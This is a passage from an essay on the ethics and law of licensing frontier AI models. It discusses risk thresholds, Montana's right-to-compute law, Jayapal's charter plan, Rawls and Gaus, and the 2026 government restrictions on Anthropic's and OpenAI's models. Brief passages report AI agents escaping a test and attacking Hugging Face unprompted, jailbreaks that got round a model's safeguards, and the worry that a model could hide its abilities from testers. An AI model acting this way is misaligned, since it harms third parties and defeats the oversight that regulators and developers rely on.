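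The wording of a numerical limit matters too. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. If the risks in the example last for a year, the shared risk is ten times the limit. The separate risks exceed the limit if 8,000 scattered deaths count as one event, but not if they count as 8,000 events. The limit is also the same for an event that kills 1,000 people and one that kills everyone. A regulator would do better to use several limits: one for the risk to each person, one for expected deaths, and a much lower one for the chance of a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

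### Fried's objection

In *Facing Up to Scarcity* (2020), the legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that theorists who oppose balancing one person's life against other people's gains can't avoid doing it once they have to deal with risk. Their view sounds convincing when someone proposes to push a man off a bridge to save five others. But city planners who approve a hospital know that a builder might fall to his death or an ambulance might hit a pedestrian. Every alternative, including building nothing, also carries some risk. Nobody can forbid all of these risks, so the theorists have to say how much risk is allowed, and Fried thinks any sensible answer must add up what different people stand to gain and lose.

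Steigleder, Kumar and Keating each seem to weigh safety against the burdens of achieving it, though they call it something else. Steigleder permits some risks, such as going to work with a bad cold, because the harm would be "relatively moderate" compared with the restrictions needed to avoid it. Kumar relies on "acceptable" limits, and Keating does not demand precautions that would threaten the activity's survival.

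One reply is that these theories object to certain ways of treating people, which most risks don't involve. Steigleder accepts that criminal courts will sometimes convict innocent people by mistake, because everyone needs the protection of criminal law. It doesn't follow that a judge may frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, even if that would save lives. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help much with AI. Developers don't intend to kill anyone, so the objection to deliberately sacrificing people doesn't apply, and the regulator still has to decide how much risk of accidental harm to allow.

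Contractualists have a better reply because they compare people one at a time. Suppose a model would help criminals attack a certain kind of chemical plant. A thousand people live beside such plants, and each would face a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, so the expected loss is one life. Fifty million other people would each gain $1 from the model. If a life is valued at $10 million, the benefits exceed the costs by $40 million. But each neighbour would bear a risk valued at $10,000 in return for $1 at most, and could reasonably reject that even though the total is positive. The developer would have to make the plants safer, remove the model's dangerous ability, or offer the neighbours enough for them to agree willingly.

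Comparing people one at a time can therefore lead to a different decision than cost-benefit analysis, which answers the charge that the two are the same method under different names. Fried's objection still applies when everyone bears the same risk and receives the same benefit. Suppose a model gave each person in the world $20 and a one-in-a-million risk of death, valued at a cost of $10. Each person would have reason to accept it, and the total benefits would also exceed the total costs. Because frontier models could endanger almost everyone, many of the hardest cases may be of this kind, unless something like the mother's fear of losing everything at once makes the catastrophe worse than this calculation allows for.

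One could also say that rights set the form of the safety standard, while evidence sets its level. Criminal trials work a little like this. The state owes an accused person the presumption of innocence, and no crime statistics could show that she must prove her innocence instead. Whether the evidence against her is strong enough depends on the facts. For AI, rights might require the developer to prove that its model is safe, forbid endangering a few people just for the convenience of others, and give those at risk some way to challenge the decision. Tests and expert judgement would then determine whether a particular model passed.

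This explains why a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer even when nobody knows whether the benefits would outweigh the costs. But evidence about how dangerous a model is can't settle whether the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in ten million. The stricter limit would be safer, but it might keep useful medicines from people for years, and no theory of rights seems precise enough to justify one limit over the other without considering that delay.

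Fried is therefore right that someone has to do some balancing, although rights can still limit what may be weighed and who may be left to bear the risk. Someone has to choose one rule for everyone where principle allows several, as Kant said of a fence around a field, and the rule would bind even those who think the danger is imaginary. Setting the number in a safety case seems to be a choice of this kind. At present each company in Europe makes the choice first, in its own framework, and the AI Office may object afterwards.

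## Right-to-compute laws and company charters

A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary may ask why it has to prove anything to the state. Montana's legislators have some sympathy with this view. They treat the use of computers as a freedom people already have, and require the government to justify restrictions on it under a demanding test. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed nearly the reverse for AI companies, whose right to operate would depend on a charter that the public could grant or refuse.

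### Montana's test

Montana passed its right-to-compute law in April 2025, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

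American courts apply a similarly worded test when a government restricts speech because of its content, and the government usually loses. Most business regulation only has to be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, a test that governments usually pass. Montana has in effect replaced that easier test with the stricter one for restrictions on computing.

Suppose Montana required a licence for powerful models. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) counts a permit as a restriction, so officials would have to show that no milder measure would be enough. In the earlier invented example, audits and incident reports cut the chance of disaster by 30% and licensing cut it by 40%. Officials would have to persuade a judge that the extra reduction of ten percentage points was itself a compelling interest. The Act gives an open-ended list of four such interests, including stopping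 fraud and harmful deepfakes, so preventing a model from helping people make a virus would surely qualify. It would be harder to defend a rule against a disaster that many experts doubt will happen.

Parts of the wording are unclear. The test refers to restrictions that infringe "citizens'" rights to property and free expression, which might exclude companies, although the James Madison Institute's *safeguarding computational liberty in america* describes the guarantee as covering organisations too. The test also protects only "lawful purposes". Officials could argue that a statute banning unlicensed releases makes them unlawful, so the test doesn't apply. A court would probably reject that reading, because under it the Act would protect nobody from any ban.

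The Act's limits on regulation bind only state and local government, and a later legislature could repeal the Act. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, developers in Montana would have to comply. The Montana Act also imposes one duty: anyone who uses a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy after deploying it. *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, describes the Act as also requiring a shutdown mechanism, but the enacted text contains no such requirement.

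The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, offers nearly the same test in the *Right to Compute Act*, its model bill for other states. The Mackinac Center lists proposals in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina. A New Hampshire House committee backed that state's bill 15–0 and the House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). Montana's approach is still unusual. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws that states enacted in the first half of the year.

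### Jayapal's charter

Jayapal published her plan on 1 October 2026 as a framework for a bill, which she has not yet introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. Smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority, and every charter would need approval again after ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, so the plan includes licensing as well as charters.

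The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) calls these conditions "a mandatory price of entry". It argues, instrumentally, that harm from AI can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop. It also promises to take power back from billionaires, which is closer to the republican complaint about domination. A company that broke the conditions could lose its charter, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* describes as a corporate death penalty. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan and points out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators must already meet public terms before doing business.

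Several of the conditions have little to do with dangerous models. Each company would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate on its board. No company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon Web Services would have to give up one or the other. The danger of an engineered virus is not a reason to break up large technology companies, though there may be other good reasons to do so. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet tell how many businesses would need a charter.

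Letting Congress decide would revive the early American practice of legislatures creating corporations one at a time, by special act. Applicants lobbied for these favours and sometimes paid bribes. During the nineteenth century the states replaced this system with general laws, under which anyone who files the right papers can form a corporation. If Congress voted on each large AI company every ten years, a company that lost could hardly tell whether legislators had objected to its safety record or its politics, so the process would fail Pettit's tough-luck test. An agency applying published criteria would do better on that test.

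### The presumption of liberty

Montana's law resembles what philosophers call the presumption of liberty. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill wrote that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. If you want to stop me from humming in the park, you need a reason, even if I have none for humming. The presumption matters most when evidence is scarce. If nobody can show whether a new model is dangerous, a presumption of liberty allows the developer to release it, while a rule that requires a safety case does not.

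The presumption can be weak, requiring the state to have some good reason to restrict people, or strong, requiring an exceptionally good one. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that people have no general right to liberty in the strong sense. When a city makes a street one-way, it restricts every driver who wanted to go the other way, but ordinary convenience is reason enough. Banning a religion needs far more justification because of what worship means to people, not because the ban takes away more freedom.

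The case for a right to compute depends partly on whether running an AI model is more like worship or more like driving down a street. A student who writes a program to publicise the governor's spending has a strong claim to be left alone, stronger than that of a company that fills a warehouse with chips to train a commercial model. Montana's definition of computational resources covers both, since it includes any technology that facilitates any form of computation. The law's drafters derive the right to compute from the rights to property and expression, which supports the student's claim much better than the company's.

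The presumption also depends on whose interference counts. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) discusses a January 2025 policy document in which OpenAI defended the freedom of developers and users to direct its tools as they see fit. He classes this mostly as negative freedom, the absence of interference, and wants regulators to also consider what people are actually able to do. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient there loses her operation even though no official has restricted her. A regulator who withholds a model that could have read a blind man's letters to him also limits what he can do.

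A developer starts with a presumption of liberty, meaning the state shouldn't stop it without a reason. Nearly every defender of this presumption accepts serious danger to others as a reason, but the presumption can't settle who decides whether the danger exists.

### Corporations and the people behind them

The developer in this argument is nearly always a corporation, and it isn't obvious that a corporation begins with any liberty. Kant thought every person has an innate right to freedom just by being human, but a corporation has whatever powers the law gives it.

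The political theorist David Ciepley develops this point in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013). By law, a corporation's assets belong to the corporation, not its shareholders. Shareholders can't demand their part of the capital back, and their personal creditors can't seize the company's buildings. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors can't normally take the shareholders' houses. Ciepley argues that people couldn't create all of these protections by private agreement. He calls corporations "franchise governments" because private individuals organise and finance them but the state gives them their governing powers.

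Economists who regard a company as a network of contracts would disagree. They argue that a bank can agree to lend to a company without any claim on the shareholders' houses, and charge more interest in return. But a pensioner whose savings are lost in an attack by AI agents never agreed to anything. In the earlier example of a $50 billion disaster, the law would mean that the developer's shareholders didn't have to pay the $40 billion the company couldn't. A state that offers this protection can reasonably ask for precautions or insurance in exchange, and the company can't easily reply that it was free to operate with limited liability anyway.

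This doesn't allow the state to demand whatever it likes. Newspapers, churches and universities are often corporations too, and a government that could attach any condition to incorporation could require a newspaper to support the president. The conditions should relate to the powers the state confers or the danger the company creates. An insurance requirement clearly relates to limited liability, but a ban on owning a search engine needs a separate argument. Jayapal's charter might also apply to three friends who sell AI services as an ordinary partnership and risk everything they own. Ciepley's argument wouldn't justify requiring a charter from them, though the danger of their product might.

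Even if the company has no innate rights, the people connected with it do. A researcher at the company may want to discuss a new training method with colleagues elsewhere. A teacher's pension fund may have bought shares under the old rules, and she could fairly complain if the state revoked the company's charter overnight. Users may depend on the product, like the blind man with his post. Of the three, the teacher probably has the weakest complaint against a rule announced well in advance, because investors know that laws change. Users may have the most serious complaint, which is the one Mill thought mattered in the case of poisons.

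A regulator should therefore weigh how refusing a license would affect these people, and can largely ignore the claim that it would wrong OpenAI or Anthropic themselves. This makes licensing easier to justify, but it still needs a justification. A rule that prevented scientists from publishing their ideas would wrong them whether they worked for a corporation or alone at home.

### What the US Constitution allows

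A developer challenging a federal licensing law in court would probably argue that the law restricted free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this argument would succeed only in part. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers use to train models, because people write, read and discuss them, but it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare this distinction to a skyscraper, whose appearance may express an idea while its lift shafts and fire exits are just functional. They also expect courts to protect text that someone writes with a model's help, because it is that person's speech, but not to give the model speech rights of its own.

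Mark and Scher think a licensing law would probably survive even if courts treated the release of a model as speech, as long as the law had proper procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to prevent a showing, and prove that the film was unprotected. Requiring the same for AI models would undermine the safety case, since the regulator would have to prove that a model was dangerous. So it matters whether weights count as speech, which the courts haven't settled.

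Secrecy would be harder to defend than licensing. If the government classified AI research to stop scientists publishing it, courts would presume the restriction unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

Administrative law creates a different obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance, so it couldn't rely on an old statute to license AI. Mark and Scher also worry that the required rulemaking procedures are too slow for AI.

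They see little difficulty with due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, but they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when. If the statute guarantees a licence to any model that passes a published test, a developer whose model has passed has an entitlement that the agency can't take away without notice and a chance to reply. If the statute instead leaves everything to the agency's discretion, the developer has no entitlement and can only hope for approval.

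Corporations can use many of these protections. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which struck down limits on corporate spending in elections, the Supreme Court described corporations as associations of citizens. Ciepley rejects this description in *Neither Persons nor Associations* (2013). Members of a chess club join to do something together, but someone who owns shares in a business corporation usually hasn't joined anything and may not even know she owns them. His objection seems right about most shareholders. But judges would have to change the law before the objection could help a regulator, and the company's researchers and users could still bring their own free speech claims.

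### Rawls and Gaus

A law can be constitutional and still coerce people for reasons they don't accept. Public justification requires reasons for coercion that all reasonable people subject to it could accept. Its defenders think free and equal people shouldn't have to obey one another's private convictions. A state may not ban pork on the grounds that a majority believes God forbids it, and one might think it likewise may not ban an AI model on the grounds that a majority believes superintelligence is near.

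John Rawls applied the requirement mainly to a society's basic structure. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that political power is legitimate when people use it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. On these fundamental matters, citizens should give one another reasons based on shared political values, such as equal liberty and public safety, and rely on common sense and uncontroversial science for facts. Rawls accepted that reasonable people will disagree about ordinary laws. They settle these disagreements by voting, and those who lose should normally obey.

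In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus made the requirement stricter by asking for a justification of each coercive rule, and looser by letting people accept a rule for different reasons. A Quaker might support a rule because of her faith and an economist because of its effects on trade. The rule is justified only if every person, after a decent amount of reflection, has sufficient reason by her own standards to prefer it to having no rule on the subject.

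The difference could determine what happens to a licensing law. Three people who have thought carefully about AI might rank four options as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical developer | Incident reports | No rule | Yearly audits | Licence |
| Worried biologist | Licence | Yearly audits | Incident reports | No rule |
| Hospital manager | Yearly audits | Incident reports | Licence | No rule |

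Yearly audits would beat each of the other options in a series of majority votes. Rawls could accept that result if the constitution was fair and the voters had relied on public reasons. For Gaus, only incident reports are justified, because they are the only rule that all three prefer to no rule. The developer can defeat audits and the licence by sincerely preferring no rule to either. Greed wouldn't be enough, since Gaus's test concerns the reasons people would have after reflection. But the developer in the example objects because it thinks the biologist has greatly overestimated the danger.

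### How far experts disagree

Many well-informed people think that others have overestimated the danger. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, so roughly half put it below 10%, and many put it far lower.

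The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same range of views about losing control of AI. Some experts think it is implausible, some think it is likely, and others think the probability is modest but take it seriously because the result would be so bad. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect people to adopt it slowly enough to keep control.

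Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety. This might mean people become worried once they understand the arguments, or that only people who are already worried bother to read them.

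These surveys and reports all came before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which should have changed some minds about whether agents can escape a test and do damage nobody asked for. The attack is much weaker evidence about whether AI could kill everyone, so a developer can still disagree with the regulator on that question without being ignorant or dishonest.

### Does disagreement defeat the rule?

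The developer in the table could use this evidence to argue that the state has no right to impose the regulator's estimate by force, because reasonable experts reject that estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise policymakers to avoid restrictions on freedom that the people affected could reasonably reject.

But the biologist can make the same argument about a release. She thinks the model could help someone start a pandemic. If the state lets the developer go ahead, she has to live with a risk that is acceptable only on the developer's estimate. Gaus's test favours the developer because "no rule" is the default. Suppose instead that the default were a ban on releasing powerful models, and that the biologist thinks release is better than the ban only if it requires a licence. The other two would accept any of the options. Her objection would then rule out audits and reports, leaving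 only the licence.

Gaus's reason for his default is that coercion is what needs a justification. A licensing law orders the developer to do something and punishes it for disobeying, whereas the absence of a law doesn't order the biologist to do anything. But the state also uses force on the developer's behalf. If the biologist tried to block the entrance to the data centre, the police would remove her. The economist and lawyer Robert Hale made this kind of point about property in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). Gaus agrees that property rules need justification too, so he can't assume that the developer's right to run its computers includes a right to put other people at serious risk.

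It still matters that only the developer receives an order. If the dispute were about something fairly harmless, such as whether chatbots make people lazy, this difference would probably be enough reason to let the developer go ahead. The difference seems much less important when the other side might die. A developer who has to wait six months can build something else, but the biologist can't avoid a pandemic by staying out of the business.

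The developer's own uncertainty also weakens its objection. In the earlier example, licensing was worth its cost if the chance of a $50 billion disaster was at least 0.25%. Suppose the developer estimates 0.01% and the biologist 1%, and the developer admits the biologist has a one-in-four chance of being right. Its overall estimate should be about 0.26% (0.75 × 0.01% + 0.25 × 1%), just enough to justify the licence. To reject the licence, the developer has to be fairly confident that those who disagree are mistaken.

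This argument needs care because the largest estimate dominates the average, so anyone could stop anything by announcing a 100% chance of disaster. An estimate should count only as far as its supporters can back it with evidence that others can examine, which is roughly what Rawls wanted from public reasons about facts. But if legislators took literally his advice to avoid controversial science, they couldn't rely on the developer's low figure either. They would have to start from claims that both sides accept, such as that agents have broken into companies and that testers can't reliably rule out worse behaviour.

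Gaus's earlier book *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996) suggests another answer. People may all have reason to want some rule about dangerous activities while disagreeing about which one. They then need an umpire, and each can have reason to accept the umpire's decision even when she thinks it mistaken. Kant reached a similar conclusion about disputes that neither party can settle. The argument works for an AI developer only if it would rather have an umpire who can require a licence than have no rule. A developer that worries about what its rivals are building might have that preference, but Gaus's theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

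A rule with conditions may be easier to justify to both sides. The law could require a short, standard test of every large model and a full review only of models that showed a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers. A developer who believes its models are harmless should expect to pass and lose little time. It could still complain that a bad test would fail safe models, but researchers can investigate the quality of the test. The biologist gets a full review in the cases she has most reason to fear, though she might still object that a clever model could hide its abilities.

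Reasonable disagreement doesn't rule out every restriction, because by the same reasoning it would rule out permission too. It does count against a rule that makes sense only if the most worried experts are right, such as a permanent ban on all large models. It also gives legislators a reason to make any restriction they pass expire after a few years, when better evidence may have narrowed the disagreement.

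### The libertarian case

Many libertarians would think this gives far too little weight to freedom. *A Kantian Case for Libertarianism* argues that Kant's ethics, properly understood, leads to a state with very few powers. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. The essay concludes that the law may forbid murder, theft and fraud, but that the state could plausibly never order people to build a bridge, go to war or even pay taxes, because that would be using them for its planners' purposes. Nozick argued similarly in the 1970s, distinguishing the goals people pursue from the constraints on what they may do to one another in pursuing them. This reasoning supports the earlier objection to penalising the developer of a harmless model in order to deter others.

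That objection is a reason to make review quick and cheap. But a licence differs from an order to build a bridge, because nobody has to train a powerful AI model. A company that chooses to can be asked to show that it won't endanger anyone, just as a driver can be asked to take a test. Constraints also protect the public. Nozick himself thought a society could forbid some risky acts before they hurt anyone, and a libertarian who rejects aggression has to say how much danger one person may create for another.

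The appeal to Kant is also selective. The essay admits that Kant was less libertarian than its argument, and treats this as his failure to follow his own deeper principles. But Kant thought the state could tax the rich to support people who couldn't support themselves. On Ripstein's reading, this follows from Kant's principles, because someone who depends on private charity for survival is subject to other people's choices. If so, Kant's state may punish theft and violence and also maintain the conditions in which nobody's safety depends on another person's goodwill.

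Dean Ball, who proposed the scheme of private certification, makes a more practical case for limiting the state. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* he calls the state a "tragic necessity" and opposes almost all regulation of AI, including pauses, bans and rules on how businesses use it. His one exception is for catastrophes that people could cause by misusing advanced models. Protecting people from such events is part of why states exist, and the market gives companies little reason to prevent them, since the damage could far exceed what any company owns.

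His remaining reason is that once models can serve as weapons, he expects the national security agencies to try to control them and keep them from the public. He calls this the worst outcome, since it would give the government an unprecedented tool of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits. He therefore argues that people who distrust the state should help write narrow rules now and put private institutions between the government and the laboratories, instead of denying that the danger exists.

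A libertarian could reply that a narrow statute won't stop a state willing to seize control of AI, and would give it a trained staff and a list of every important model. That risk is real, but officials who want to act can do so without a statute, and a company has a better chance of resisting them if the law sets out grounds for refusal that a judge can enforce. Ball's prediction is a reason to limit the regulator carefully. It doesn't show that the regulator has a right to rule, because no one gains a right to power just because they will take it anyway.

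Ball's exception may also be too narrow. He limits it to human misuse and is sceptical that an AI system would itself try to harm humanity. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and they didn't need to be hostile to anyone to do it. If a similar accident shut down a power grid, the damage could bankrupt the developer just as a terrorist attack could, and the people without electricity would have the same claim to protection. Three of his four reasons apply unchanged to such accidents, and national security agencies are unlikely to ignore them either.

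## Government approval of models without a statute

In summer 2026 US officials kept the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models from most of the companies' customers, although no statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. They used an export-control law to restrict Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit access itself. When Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States already had a kind of licensing, but without the published rules and appeals that usually come with it.

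### What officials did

The administration had considered a formal system in May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how quickly attackers might exploit security flaws. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, compared the idea to the review of new medicines. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much milder. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The order states that nothing in this section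 authorises a mandatory licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, which the company had just released, and a related model, Mythos 5. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government's order therefore caused American users to lose access too, although it didn't mention them.

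A second letter let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to two conditions, which MeriTalk reports as stronger safeguards and closer cooperation with the government. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He could have meant only that Fable was secure, but the word could cover much more.

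OpenAI limited the release of its new model without a government order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that on 26 June, at the government's request, the company released the model only to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) go further, saying that the government had to clear each customer first. The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the company had a green light for a full release, which followed two days later. A White House official denied that there was a green light, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

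### What remains in dispute

David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, says a trusted partner showed the government a way round Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after it refused. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Neither side has published enough for outsiders to tell who is right. This is the only alleged refusal, so there is little evidence about what happens to a company that turns the government down. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate two weeks later, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who says the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models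 went offline.

UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that in February Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department then labelled it a "supply chain risk". That dispute was about military use of a model, not government approval of releases, but it may help to explain the June order. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This could reflect a grudge or a sincere belief that Fable's safeguards were worse than its rivals'. No published document connects the "supply chain risk" label to the order.

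The legal basis is also uncertain. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers someone who types a question and receives an answer, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers. But Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory at least plausible on its face, though he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

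Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House wrote to Lutnick asking what standard he had applied, what evidence he had, and who would decide when the models could return. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models in the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to.

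The claim that MONITOR would formalise this practice is therefore partly right. GPT-5.6 was released only after government testing and what looked very much like permission. But the administration officially requires no permission, so a law that required it would also change who is accountable for the decision.

### The same models, blocked on the same days

Suppose Congress had passed a licensing law in 2025, and an agency with published tests would have blocked the same models on the same days as the informal system. Both systems would prevent the same harm, and customers would lose the same service. It isn't obvious that anyone would still have a complaint about the informal system.

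Anthropic designed Fable's safeguards without knowing what standard the government would apply. The company distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden help, from narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. It thought nobody could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so it tried to make universal ones very hard to develop and to catch attackers through monitoring. Officials then restricted the model over what Anthropic understood to be a narrow jailbreak. They may have been right to want a stricter standard, but Anthropic could have met that standard only if someone had told the company about it beforehand.

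Citizens would have grounds to complain about approvals as well as refusals. Someone who thought GPT-5.6 too dangerous couldn't find out what standard the testers had used or ask a court to review their decision, since officially there was no decision. If the model later helped criminals shut down a hospital, both OpenAI and the government could deny responsibility, OpenAI because government experts had tested the model and the government because it had never officially approved it.

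### King Rex

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller invented a ruler with similar problems in *The Morality of Law* (1964). King Rex wants to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. At first he decides each case without general rules. Then he writes a code but keeps it secret. Next he makes rules for things people have already done, rules nobody can understand, rules that contradict one another, rules nobody can obey, and rules that change every day. When he finally produces a decent code, he doesn't follow it in his own decisions. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any of these ways would have made no law at all, rather than bad law.

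Lutnick's letter went to one company and became public only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from countries such as Russia and China, but restricted every foreign national and did not explain what the military use was. Technically it applied only to the future, since Anthropic was not penalized for having launched Fable, but its reasons were new and the company had already released the model. The letter also fits badly with the president's disclaimer of mandatory licensing. It didn't contradict the disclaimer, which says that one part of the executive order creates no power to require licenses, because Commerce was using a different law.

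Officials often give orders to particular people, as when an inspector closes a dirty restaurant, so the fact that the letter named one company is not enough reason to object to it. Raz argues in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977) that particular orders should be made under general rules that are public, clear and fairly stable. The restaurant owner can read the hygiene code before the inspector arrives, and can compare her kitchen with the one next door. The export rules are public, but they don't specify how good a developer's model may be at hacking, or how hard its safeguards must be to break.

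### A sharp knife

Raz and Fuller want nearly the same things from law but disagree about why. Raz compares the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife. A knife must be sharp to cut well, whether in surgery or murder, and law must be public and clear to guide behaviour, whatever its aims. A cruel government could therefore follow the rule of law while pursuing wicked ends. On Raz's account, Anthropic's main complaint is that the government's standard couldn't guide it. That complaint also concerns results, because a developer that knows the standard can build better safeguards before release.

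Fuller valued governing by rules for more than its efficiency. He thought it treats people as responsible agents, who can understand a rule, follow it, and answer for breaking it, while a ruler who punishes people under secret rules treats them as things to be managed. Jeremy Waldron adds, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), that deciding what to do about a person is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a crumbling house, because the person has her own view of how the rule applies to her. That is why courts let people present evidence and question the other side's witnesses, and give them reasons for the decision.

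The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Raz also thinks that law must follow these principles to respect people's dignity, which includes their ability to plan their future. But he values following them mainly as a way to avoid a wrong that law itself makes possible, and he thinks other goals can sometimes outweigh it.

Repeated private meetings might eventually satisfy much of what Raz asks for, at least for large companies. OpenAI's experts in Washington could learn what worried the testers and tell their colleagues. A start-up with no staff there would learn much less. Even in OpenAI's meetings, officials could listen and then ignore what it said. Waldron would want someone impartial to hear both sides, and an official who had to give reasons for the decision.

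The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and they, unlike the company, have a dignity that can be insulted. Suppose one of them was a Canadian engineer who had spent a year making Fable safer. The order would have locked her out because of her nationality, with no hearing and no suggestion that she had done anything wrong. Rozenshtein notes that people like her might have been the ones who could fix the problem. That makes the order look foolish, but she would have a complaint even if her colleagues had managed well without her.

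### Plans that have to stay secret

Kant proposed a test for political decisions in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). A plan is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would make everyone justly resist it. One of his examples is a ruler who promises to help an ally but secretly intends to back out if helping becomes inconvenient. If he announced this intention, no one would make an alliance with him.

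Kant's test applies to principles, so it allows the government to keep some facts secret. Commerce could announce, "We restrict models that give hackers serious new abilities, and we keep our test questions secret so that nobody can cheat." Most developers would accept that, even if they disliked the result. Commerce could hardly announce that it is stricter with companies that have annoyed the defence secretary. If that was part of the reason for the June order, the order fails the test; otherwise it may pass.

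But the test is fairly easy to pass. It asks whether officials could publish their principle, so they might pass without ever publishing it. Kant also admits that passing doesn't prove a plan just, since someone powerful enough can announce an unjust plan without fearing resistance. A government could openly favour the president's friends if it were sure no company would dare object.

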